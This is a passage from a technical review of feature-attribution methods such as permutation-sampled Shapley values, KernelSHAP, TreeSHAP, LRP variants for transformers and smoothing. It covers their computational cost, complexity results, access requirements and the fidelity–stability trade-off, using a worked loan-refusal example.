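| RISE, N masks | N forward | 4,000 (N = 4,000) |
| LIME, N altered copies | N forward | 1,000 (N = 1,000) |
| Sampled Shapley values, m orders | m(d − 1) + 2 forward | 11,602 (m = 400) |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d forward | 1,073,741,824 |

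A gradient takes the same number of passes however many features the input has, so gradients are practical for images with a million pixels. Hiding one pixel at a time would take a million passes for the same image, so users of occlusion hide patches instead. With integrated gradients, users can check whether the number of steps, m, is large enough by running two more forward passes, one on the input and one on the reference. If the attributions do not sum to the difference between those two scores, the user needs more steps.

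The number of passes gives only a rough estimate of the running time, because a graphics processor can handle many queries at once if its memory can hold them. The queries in the table don't depend on each other's results, except that each backward pass has to follow its forward pass. Splitting the queries across ten machines cuts the running time to a tenth but doesn't change the total cost. At one dollar per machine-hour and a millisecond per pass, the 11,602 passes for sampled Shapley values cost a third of a cent. If a supplier charges a tenth of a cent for each query to its model, the same explanation costs $11.60.

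Using several reference inputs multiplies the number of model evaluations. Exact Shapley values for the loan model take 16 evaluations with one approved applicant as the reference. With 100 approved applicants, they take 1,501, because each of the 15 combinations that reset at least one feature needs 100 evaluations and the combination that resets none needs one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that users often replace the full training set with a moderate sample, sometimes chosen by clustering so that a few records cover the range of the data.

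### Sampling Shapley values

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Permutation sampling starts from the reference input, draws a random order, and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each feature.

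For the loan model, suppose the first order is history, delinquency, utilisation, inquiries. The score starts at the reference and is 0, 3, 7 and 9.5 above it after each successive switch, so the credits are 0, 3, 4 and 2.5. The credits sum to 9.5 for every order, so the estimates are additive however few orders the user draws. Chen and colleagues point out that working through a whole order also halves the number of evaluations, because the score after one switch is the starting point for the next.

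History gets a credit of 4 if it comes after utilisation and 0 otherwise. This credit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so its average over m sampled orders has a standard error of 2/√m. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. It is 0.2 with 100 orders, 0.1 with 400 and 0.05 with 1,600.

Sampling is unnecessary for four features, because 16 evaluations give the exact answer. But suppose the lender's model had 26 more features and no further joint effects. The standard error for history after 400 orders would still be 0.1. Sampling would take 11,602 evaluations, or about 12 seconds, while the exact calculation would take 12 days. The estimate is precise enough for a notice with two reasons, because the value for inquiries is 2.5, which is 0.5 higher than the values for history and utilisation.

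Some ways of sampling need fewer orders. One can estimate each feature separately and use more evaluations for features whose credits vary. One is enough for delinquency, whose credit is 3 in every order. Antithetic sampling pairs each order with its reverse. History comes before utilisation in exactly one of the two, so a single pair gives the exact value of 2. The result is exact only because the loan model has no joint effects among three or more features. Chen and colleagues cite work in which antithetic sampling converged almost as fast as the best of several more complex schemes.

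#### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, obtain Shapley values from a linear fit like LIME's. They show that LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values in general, and derive the weights that do:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

Here S is the set of features kept at the applicant's values, and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In the loan model, each set of one or three features has weight 1/4, and each set of two has weight 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the fit must reproduce the scores of the reference and the applicant exactly.

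KernelSHAP draws sets at random with probabilities proportional to these weights and queries the model on each. It then fits the linear model by least squares, constraining the coefficients to sum to the score difference. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Every query helps estimate all of them, so Lundberg and Lee needed fewer evaluations than when they sampled each feature separately. Using every set takes time of order 2^d + d³, where the d³ term is the time needed to solve the regression.

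The original KernelSHAP came without guidance on how many sets to sample. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) studied how the variance of the estimates depends on this number, n. They proved that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n for a modified, unbiased version, and observed the same rate for the original but could not prove it. At this rate, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. On four data sets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error, while the original's bias was negligible.

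Covert and Lee's main improvement was to pair each sampled set of features with its complement, the set of all other features. This made the original KernelSHAP nine times faster on average, with gains ranging from 2.5 times on a breast-cancer data set to almost 14 times on German credit records.

They also proposed a stopping rule. The program estimates the standard error while it runs, by comparing several small batches of samples, and stops when the largest standard error is below a fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If σ is the largest standard deviation for a single sample, the forecast number of samples is

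N = (1/t²) · (σ / gap)²

The same rule applies to ordinary permutation sampling. On the four-feature loan model, σ is 2 and the gap is 3 − 2 = 1, so t = 0.01 requires 40,000 orders and t = 0.05 requires 1,600. A reported running time for sampled Shapley values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the error at which the program stopped.

### Using the structure of the model

A program with access to a model's internals may not need sampling to compute Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. This takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

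TreeSHAP does something similar for decision trees. Suppose a tree checks whether an applicant's history is short and, if so, whether her utilisation is high. The tree adds 4 to the score if both are true and nothing otherwise. Half of the training applicants have a short history, and a fifth of those have high utilisation. When a feature is absent, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by these shares.

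Only the leaf worth 4 matters here. To find the value for history, TreeSHAP averages the share of the weight that reaches that leaf when utilisation is absent (0.2) and when it is present (1). Each case has a Shapley weight of 1/2, so the average is 0.6. Switching history from absent to present raises the share that passes the first check from 0.5 to 1, so the value for history is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. The same steps give 4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 2.4 for utilisation. These differ from the earlier values of 2 and 2 because the reference is now a mixture of training applicants instead of one approved applicant.

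Tree SHAP saves time because Shapley weights depend only on the size of a set. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, describes keeping one running total for each set size on the way down the tree, instead of treating every set separately. A path with D features needs D + 1 totals instead of 2^D terms. Updating the totals for each feature takes time of order D² per leaf, or TLD² for T trees with L leaves each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the running time of the direct calculation as order TLM·2^M for M features. With 1,000 trees of depth 6, 64 leaves each and 30 features, the two formulas give about 2.3 million and 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors.

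Later algorithms reduce the time further, sometimes by using more memory. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reports a running time that grows with LD per tree and input instead of LD², where L is the number of leaves and D is the tree's depth. Fast TreeSHAP v2 matches this after a preparatory step, but it stores L·2^D numbers per tree. That is 4,096 numbers for a full tree of depth 6 and over four billion for one of depth 16.

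Oblivious trees, which apply the same test at every node of a given level, allow even faster explanations. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes computing the attributions for every leaf in advance. This takes on the order of 280,000 steps for a tree with 64 leaves. Explaining the prediction for an applicant then takes at most six comparisons per tree to find her leaf, followed by a lookup of the stored attributions.

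### When exact Shapley values are tractable

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the size covers the model, the number of features and the description of the data. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

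The results depend on how the Shapley value treats absent features. Baseline SHAP takes their values from one reference input, as in the loan model. Interventional SHAP draws them from the data regardless of the present features. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the present features, so a short history would also change the likely values of the applicant's other features.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average score, up to a polynomial factor. The proof assumes that the features are independent, that each has finitely many values, and that the model computes its score in polynomial time. The average can be calculated from the SHAP values because they sum to the input's score minus the average. To calculate the SHAP values from averages, the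 proof uses the model's average score under several altered sets of feature probabilities. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the total, for each set size, of the average scores when the features in a set are fixed at the input's values, and these totals determine the SHAP values.

SHAP values are tractable to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of trees. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units and, surprisingly, for logistic regression. Logistic regression is hard when the output being explained is the probability. Its log-odds are a linear function of the features, so explaining them requires only the one-line formula for linear models.

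Correlated features make conditional SHAP much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the computation is NP-hard when the data follow a naive Bayes model, in which one variable influences all the others, even if the explained model only outputs one of its features. It is #P-hard when the probabilities come from the rows of a data set. The computation can be hard even for a simple model because conditional SHAP can credit features that the model never uses if they carry information about features it does use.

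TreeSHAP can compute exact values quickly despite the second result only because it computes a different quantity. Its values are exact for its own rule, which follows both branches of a split and weights them by their shares of the training data, but this rule does not always give the true conditional average.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) that SHAP scores for a yes-or-no classifier built from logic gates can be computed in polynomial time if the inputs to each "and" gate share no features and at most one input to each "or" gate can be true at a time. Decision trees meet both conditions. Dropping either one makes the problem #P-hard. The longer version, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), extends the polynomial-time result to independent features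 with any probabilities and any finite number of values.

The longer version also shows that SHAP values can be hard to approximate. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "short history and high utilisation" or "delinquency and recent inquiries". Even if each condition names at most two features and all combinations of feature values are equally likely, no efficient randomised algorithm can guarantee SHAP values to within any chosen percentage, under standard assumptions. For similar lists with longer conditions, even deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is intractable. A model's SHAP values can therefore be hard to compute even when the model is easy to read.

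Sampling remains useful for such a model because it controls the absolute error. An estimate within 0.1 of the true value is enough to tell 3 from 2, but not 0.002 from 0.001. If the lender instead added points for each condition met and explained the total, exact values would be easy to compute for independent features, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in tree ensembles, assuming features with finitely many values. The table combines its results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues.

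| Model | Baseline or interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP, independent features | Conditional SHAP, probabilities from a data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add tree outputs | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Tree ensembles that take a majority vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

The polynomial-time results in the first column hold even for data that follow a hidden Markov model, which can represent many kinds of correlation between features. Majority voting makes the calculation hard because it turns a sum of tree outputs into a yes-or-no answer.

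For neural networks, limiting width makes explanations easier to compute than limiting depth does. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) examined interventional SHAP for binarized networks, whose weights and inner values are all +1 or −1. Exact SHAP is hard to compute even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units in a layer, stays below a fixed limit. The time contains a factor R^W, where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that must agree before a unit switches on. With R = 5, this factor is about 10 million at a width of 10 and about 95 trillion at a width of 20, and ordinary networks are far wider.

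They also proved that for trees, summed ensembles and linear models, computation time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size if enough processors work in parallel. This assumes that both the model and the data distribution can be written as a tensor train, a chain of small tables that are multiplied together.

Causal knowledge can also reduce the number of cases. Do-Shapley values measure the effect of setting features to given values in a causal model of the world, where changing one feature may change others. The algorithm in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) groups feature sets that have the same effect, so the amount of computation depends on the number of distinct groups instead of the 2^d possible sets of d features. The method requires the user to know the causal structure.

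All the hardness theorems concern the worst case as models grow. Unless widely held assumptions about complexity are false, they rule out a general algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for wide neural networks in polynomial time, as TreeSHAP does for trees. Computing exact values for a neural network with ten features is still feasible, since it takes 1,024 evaluations per reference input.

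### Learned explainers

A learned explainer moves most of the cost to a single training run. FastSHAP, which Chen and colleagues describe, trains a network to output all d Shapley values for any input in one forward pass. It applies the KernelSHAP fit to many inputs at once, choosing the network's weights θ to minimise

E_x E_S [ ( v_x(S) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ(x; θ) )² ]

where x is a training input, S is a random set drawn with the KernelSHAP weights, v_x(S) is the rise in the score when the features in S are present, and φᵢ(x; θ) is the network's attribution for feature i. Training needs scores for random feature sets but no precomputed Shapley values. FastSHAP estimates conditional SHAP, so it also needs a surrogate model, trained to predict the original model's output when features are missing.

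A network that minimised this error perfectly would return exact Shapley values. Real networks only approximate them, and Chen and colleagues note that two training runs produce different explainers. The user of a sampling method can reduce the error for one applicant by drawing more orders, but running a learned explainer again returns the same values with the same errors.

Training pays off only after enough explanations. If training costs C, each explanation from the learned explainer costs a, and each explanation from the method it replaces costs b, then n explanations cost C + na with the explainer and nb without it. The explainer is cheaper when

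n > C / (b − a)

Suppose an explainer takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to train and then a millisecond per applicant. If it replaces permutation sampling, which takes 11.6 seconds per applicant, it recovers the training time after about 3,100 explanations. If it replaces occlusion, which takes 0.031 seconds, it needs 1.2 million explanations. If the existing method is as fast as the explainer, as TreeSHAP may be for a small ensemble, the training time is never recovered.

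The lender also has to retrain the explainer whenever she changes the model, because the explainer has learned the old model's attributions. The break-even number therefore applies to each version of the model. A lender who updates her model every month and explains 2,000 refusals a month would never recover the ten hours, because each version falls short of 3,100 explanations.

A more realistic formula includes tuning and checking. If the developer trains the explainer k times to find good settings, then compares it with the slower method on r applicants, the break-even point becomes

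n > (kC + rb) / (b − a)

With five training runs and 500 applicants to check, the formula gives about 16,000 explanations per version. A lender with fewer refusals may still want a learned explainer if applicants need an answer immediately, because the formula compares total computing time and doesn't include waiting time.

### The cost of checking, and what to report

Testing an explanation can take longer than producing it. A deletion curve for 30 features adds only 30 forward passes, but measuring input stability requires rerunning the explanation method on altered copies of each input. Agarwal and colleagues' test on 100 people requires 5,100 explanations, which take more than 16 hours at 11.6 seconds each. Tests of retraining stability and remove-and-retrain tests also require training more models.

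Testing an explanation can also be as hard as computing it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability score that compares a model's explanations before and after merging redundant features. It proves that computing this score exactly is #P-hard in the worst case if the explanations are exact Shapley values, because a fast method for computing the score could also be used to compute a Shapley value quickly.

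Sokol and Flach suggest reporting either a formula for how the cost grows or a measured time. Their example is the average time to explain one data point over 1,000 runs, with fixed settings, on a single-core processor with 16 GB of memory. They also want separate figures for explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model, if a method does both. This is a good start, but an average time on stated hardware does not reveal how precise the explanations were or how long the model itself took. An invented report for the 30-feature lender could add both:

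| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Method and settings | permutation sampling, 400 orders, one reference input |
| Queries to the model | 11,602 per explanation |
| Time per query | 1 millisecond, one at a time |
| Time per explanation | 11.6 seconds on average over 1,000 runs; slowest run 13 seconds |
| Hardware and peak memory | one processor core; 0.5 of 16 GB |
| Largest standard error | 0.1 in log-odds |
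| One-off cost | 3 hours to choose the number of orders |
| Cost after a model update | 1 hour to recheck the standard error |

Another lender can estimate the computing time for her own model from the number of queries and the time per query. If her model takes 20 milliseconds per query and also has 30 features, an explanation with the same settings will take almost four minutes per applicant. She can use the standard error to decide whether she needs all 400 orders. If she can accept an error of 0.2 and her model's joint effects are similar in size, 100 orders are enough, and each explanation will take about a minute.

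## Which models a method can be applied to

Permutation sampling works on almost any model because it uses only the model's scores, but it takes the lender up to a minute per applicant. TreeSHAP would be much faster, but she can use it only if her model consists of decision trees.

Besides model-agnostic methods, Sokol and Flach distinguish class-specific methods, which work with one family of models, such as linear models, and model-specific methods, which work with one kind of model, such as decision trees. The line between a family and a kind is vague, and developers use the labels loosely. In shapiq, a software package for computing Shapley values, the tree explainer is labelled "model-specific", although it handles single trees, random forests and boosted ensembles from several libraries. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, call their method model-agnostic, but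 it works only on neural networks. It has to trace every operation in the network's calculation, so an engineer who can only query the model cannot use it.

### What access a method needs

It is more useful to ask what a method needs access to.

| Access | What it lets the user do | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | see whether a changed input changes the decision | searches for counterfactuals; small trees fitted to the labels |
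| Probabilities or scores | measure how far the output moves | occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP, permutation sampling |
| Gradients | measure the effect of tiny changes | plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad |
| Inner values and structure | follow the calculation | Grad-CAM, attention heatmaps, relevance propagation, TreeSHAP |
| Training data | fill in absent features with realistic values | marginal and conditional SHAP, FastSHAP |
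| Permission to retrain | change the model itself | readable replacements; remove-and-retrain tests |

Occlusion can reveal much less from labels than from scores. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are at least 3 above the reference. The refused applicant is 9.5 above it, and resetting any one of her four features leaves her at 5.5 or more. She is still refused each time, so occlusion using only labels returns zero for every feature. A search over pairs is more informative, because resetting delinquency together with either history or utilisation brings her down to 2.5, and she is approved.

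The rows are not strictly cumulative. TreeSHAP needs the structure of the trees but no gradients. A bank may hold its applicants' records but buy its model from a supplier who reveals only probabilities. The bank could then use KernelSHAP, because that method combines queries to the model with a set of reference records.

### Running on a model and explaining it faithfully

"Applicable" can mean only that a method runs on a model, or also that its explanations are faithful. For example, the plain gradient runs on the loan model with a sharp threshold but misses the rule that adds 4 to the score.

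The gap also appears in large models. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Grad-CAM adapted to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They measured fidelity as the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and one for removing the most relevant first, so a higher score is better. On film reviews classified by the language model LLaMa 2, the adapted Grad-CAM scored −0.82, while a random ranking scored −0.01.

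*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) compared heatmap methods across architectures in a benchmark called LATEC. Most methods kept a similar rank when the architecture changed, so a method chosen for one network is often a reasonable choice for another. A method with a consistent rank can still be unfaithful, since a poor method can rank low on every architecture.

Grad-CAM and its relatives were one exception. Klein and colleagues suggest that the late layers these methods rely on represent different things in different networks. In a transformer, attention lets each image patch take in information from all the others, so the values at one position may not describe that patch. Klein and colleagues recommend averaging maps from several layers, which can make the heatmap less precise. The other exception was layer-wise relevance propagation, whose rank differed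 between convolutional networks and transformers, especially on 3D data.

### Relevance propagation on transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖ·wₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

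Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit adds 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries and has a relevance of 5.5, delinquency receives 3 and inquiries 2.5. The total relevance is the same in every layer, apart from what ε and any constant terms absorb. This property, called conservation, makes the attributions sum to the score.

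The rule suits weighted sums, but transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. In an attention step, each word's new values are a weighted sum of values from all the words, and the weights are also computed from the words. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed the effect of computing relevance as the gradient times the input, a common default. For the loan model's product 4·h·u, this calculation assigns 4 to history and 4 to utilisation, a total of 8 for a term worth 4.

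They found a worse failure in LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of values to a standard spread. Doubling all the values barely changes its output, so the products of gradient and input add up to almost zero. The share of relevance that remains is ε / (ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the values and ε is a small constant in LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

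Their remedy, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. This restores conservation, but it gives no relevance to whatever determined the attention weights. If utilisation were an attention weight in the loan model, history would receive all 4 and utilisation nothing. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, instead splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, giving 2 to each, and passes relevance on to the words that determined the attention weights. The table gives both methods' fidelity scores.

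| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | not run | not run |
| AttnLRP (with γ-rule on photographs) | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions to reduce noise. On photographs, it accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP, so the new attention rules made little difference there, though they made more on text.

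A different test favours CP-LRP on short texts. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed one word at a time from film reviews and compared the resulting changes in the score with the attributions. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. With removal curves, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

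You et al. also show that AttnLRP's attributions depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting gives 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion with zero gives 24 to each factor in both cases. If the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, this dependence on order should count as an error, because both orders produce the same output for every input.

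*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) added rules for a part of the transformer that earlier rules left out: positional encodings, the numbers that represent the position of each word or patch. On vision transformers of three sizes, this version was better than AttnLRP at identifying patches that could be removed harmlessly, but it was worse in half the comparisons when the most important patches were removed first. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes choosing the most faithful combination of rules separately for each of three architectures.

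The need for new rules also creates programming work. Lee and Millan Arias note that the AttnLRP software requires a modified copy of the code for each supported model. They wrote rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which most networks are built. These rules covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 architectures, including Whisper, a speech recogniser, and Mamba, a language model without attention. However, they used only two image networks to test fidelity by removing parts of the input. For two language models, they checked whether the top-ranked word lay in the correct answer, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of fidelity.

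LATEC did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP. For transformers, Klein and colleagues used an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions, and they cited *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) on the loss of conservation. Their advice to replace LRP with a method that combines relevance with attention is therefore reasonable for the version they tested, but their results give little evidence about later versions.

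### Images, categories and correlated features

LIME and KernelSHAP can run on an image with a million pixels only if the user first groups the pixels into a grid or into superpixels (patches of similar colour). Klein and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on this grouping and that tuning it for individual images took a lot of time. LIME had the best average fidelity rank of 14 methods on point clouds (3D shapes made of separate points), but was near the bottom of 17 on images.

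Categorical variables cause a different problem. Many models represent occupation with one column per possible job, putting a 1 in the column for the person's job and 0 in the rest. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME changes these columns independently, which creates people with two occupations or none. KernelSHAP has a similar problem if its reference records are averages of clusters, because the average of two job codes may not correspond to any job. Patel avoided both problems by treating each categorical variable as one feature and using 40 real people as references.

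Another approach, documented by the software company Seldon, is to compute SHAP values for all the columns and add up those that belong to one category. The sum can differ from the value for the category as a whole. Suppose a model adds 6 to its output only when two columns of a category and one other feature all take the applicant's values. Each of the three has a SHAP value of 2, so the category's columns sum to 4. If the category counts as one feature, the 6 is split between two features instead of three, and the category's value is 3.

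The form of a numerical feature can also affect the explanation. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. But 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the bands, kept the same class while their SHAP value for age moved by more than sampling noise would normally explain. The order of the features barely changed. Patel points out that the model received different inputs, so the explanation method did not cause the whole effect.

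When features are correlated, any method that resets them independently creates unlikely inputs, such as an applicant with a one-year credit history and a five-year-old delinquency. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit this by building a biased model that gives unbiased outputs on such inputs, so that LIME and SHAP miss the bias in its decisions about real people.

### Why two SHAP tools can disagree

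Two tools that both compute SHAP values correctly can return different numbers for the same model, mainly because they treat absent features differently. Sarpong and Commey note that interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, agrees with conditional SHAP only when the features are independent.

The tree used earlier to illustrate TreeSHAP, which adds 4 when an applicant has a short history and high utilisation, shows the size of the effect. In that example, half of the applicants have a short history, and a fifth of those have high utilisation. Suppose that three fifths of the other half also have high utilisation, so that 40 per cent of all applicants do.

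| Treatment of absent features | Short history | High utilisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved applicant as reference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Marginal, all training applicants | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Conditional, matching applicants | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| TreeSHAP, following both branches | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

When only the short history is present, for example, marginal SHAP uses the rate of high utilisation among all applicants, which is 40 per cent, and gets an average of 1.6. Conditional SHAP uses the rate among applicants with a short history, which is 20 per cent, and gets 0.8.

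Default settings differ between tools and versions. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that in the standard shap package, KernelSHAP estimates marginal values, while TreeSHAP follows both branches if the user supplies no reference data. The tree explainer's default is "auto" in one version of the SHAP documentation and "interventional" in another. shapiq follows both branches by default.

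Two tools that use the same rule can still give different values if their reference data differ. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the values computed against each reference record separately. In the original loan model, delinquency has a value of 3 if no reference applicant has a delinquency, but 1.5 if half do.

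Tools may also explain different outputs, such as log-odds or probability. Suppose the approved applicant's log-odds of default are −8, a probability of 0.03 per cent. The refused applicant's are then 1.5, or 82 per cent. The Shapley values for log-odds rank delinquency and inquiries above history and utilisation. Explaining the probability instead reverses that order, with about 22 percentage points each for history and utilisation, 20 for delinquency and 17 for inquiries, so a notice giving the top two reasons would list two different ones. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* has a "probability" option, but it only approximately rescales the log-odds values, and multiplying them by a common factor could not reproduce this reversal.

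Some differences between explanations are sampling noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared runs with different random seeds on the same model. The top three features were the same in 77.0 per cent of comparisons for marginal SHAP and 83.9 per cent for conditional SHAP. An engineer comparing two tools should therefore run each several times before looking for another cause. Patel warns that KernelSHAP's default settings can also drop features from the fit, which sets their values to exactly zero and breaks additivity.

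Researchers disagree about how to treat absent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues against using conditional SHAP at all, because it treats correlation as causation. Under either view, there is strong reason not to use conditional SHAP for a refusal notice, which must not name a factor that the model never used.

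### What a statement of applicability should list

To rule a method in or out, an engineer needs more detail than the model class, feature types and caveats on Sokol and Flach's fact sheet:

- the access the method needs to the model, and any reference or training data;
- the architectures it runs on, and any changes to the model's code;
- the architectures on which someone has tested its fidelity, with the test used and the score of a random ranking;
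- the feature types it accepts, and how it groups pixels or the columns of a category;
- how it fills in absent features, and whether it assumes that features are independent;
- the output it explains, including the units;
- the software version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

If a lender's model supplier returns only a probability for each query, the lender can't use gradients, TreeSHAP or relevance propagation, because they need access to the model's internals. It can still use KernelSHAP if it has real applicants' records to use as references. The lender can convert the probabilities to log-odds before running KernelSHAP, but it has to decide which of the two its notices should explain.

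## When fidelity and stability conflict

A list of attributions that is the same for every refused applicant is perfectly stable but has no fidelity. Yeh and colleagues point out that its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible score, because it never changes with the input. Making explanations more stable can move them towards this constant list, so it matters how much stability a method can gain before its fidelity falls.

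Fidelity and stability can conflict only when what the explanation describes has changed, either because the input is slightly different or because the lender has retrained the model. Run-to-run stability does not conflict with fidelity, because drawing more samples reduces both the variation between runs and the error.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

The usual way to improve input stability is smoothing, which means averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad does this with gradients, but smoothing works with any attribution method φ:

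φₖ(x) = ∫ φ(z) · k(x, z) dz

Here k(x, z) is the weight that the nearby input z gets in the explanation of x.

Smoothing can also make an explanation more faithful. The ripple 0.001·sin(1000u) in the loan score makes the gradient for utilisation swing between 3 and 5. Averaging over copies whose utilisation varies by about 0.01 cancels the ripple and gives a steady 4, which is also what the applicant would gain by clearing her balance.

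Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothing. One is that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x is at most the weighted average of the original explanation's max-sensitivity around x, so isolated spikes lose most of their effect. The other concerns infidelity, the mean squared error when an attribution forecasts drops in the score:

INFD(φₖ, x) ≤ [ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) ] · ∫ INFD(φ, z) · k(x, z) dz

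The numerator of C₁ measures how much the actual drops in the model's score at nearby inputs differ from those at x, and its denominator measures the error in predicting the drops at x from the explanations of nearby inputs. C₁ is therefore small when the explanation varies much more than the model does. C₂ is the share of this prediction error that remains after averaging. It is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of nearby explanations are in opposite directions. Both constants are worst-case values over all inputs.

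If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the bound is 0.5/0.8, so the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most 62.5 per cent of the average infidelity of the original explanations for nearby inputs. The theorem guarantees an improvement on that average whenever C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but this range is too wide, because the bound's denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is zero when C₁ is 1/4 and negative above that.

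They also prove that an explanation which varies much more than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. This excess variation is error, so removing it improves both fidelity and stability. Once the explanation varies no more than the model does, the proof gives no reason to expect that reducing variation further will improve both.

Their experiments fit this account. The table shows max-sensitivity and infidelity before and after smoothing. Lower values are better for both, and infidelity values can be compared only within a row.

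| Explanation and images | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Gradient × input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient × input, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Infidelity never rose, but outside the handwritten digits it mostly fell only slightly. When Yeh and colleagues widened the noise on the digits, infidelity fell at first and then rose, while sensitivity kept falling. One therefore cannot tell from sensitivity alone when to stop widening the noise. They also computed the explanation that minimises infidelity when squares of an image are blanked out. On ImageNet, this explanation had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

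### What smoothing can cost

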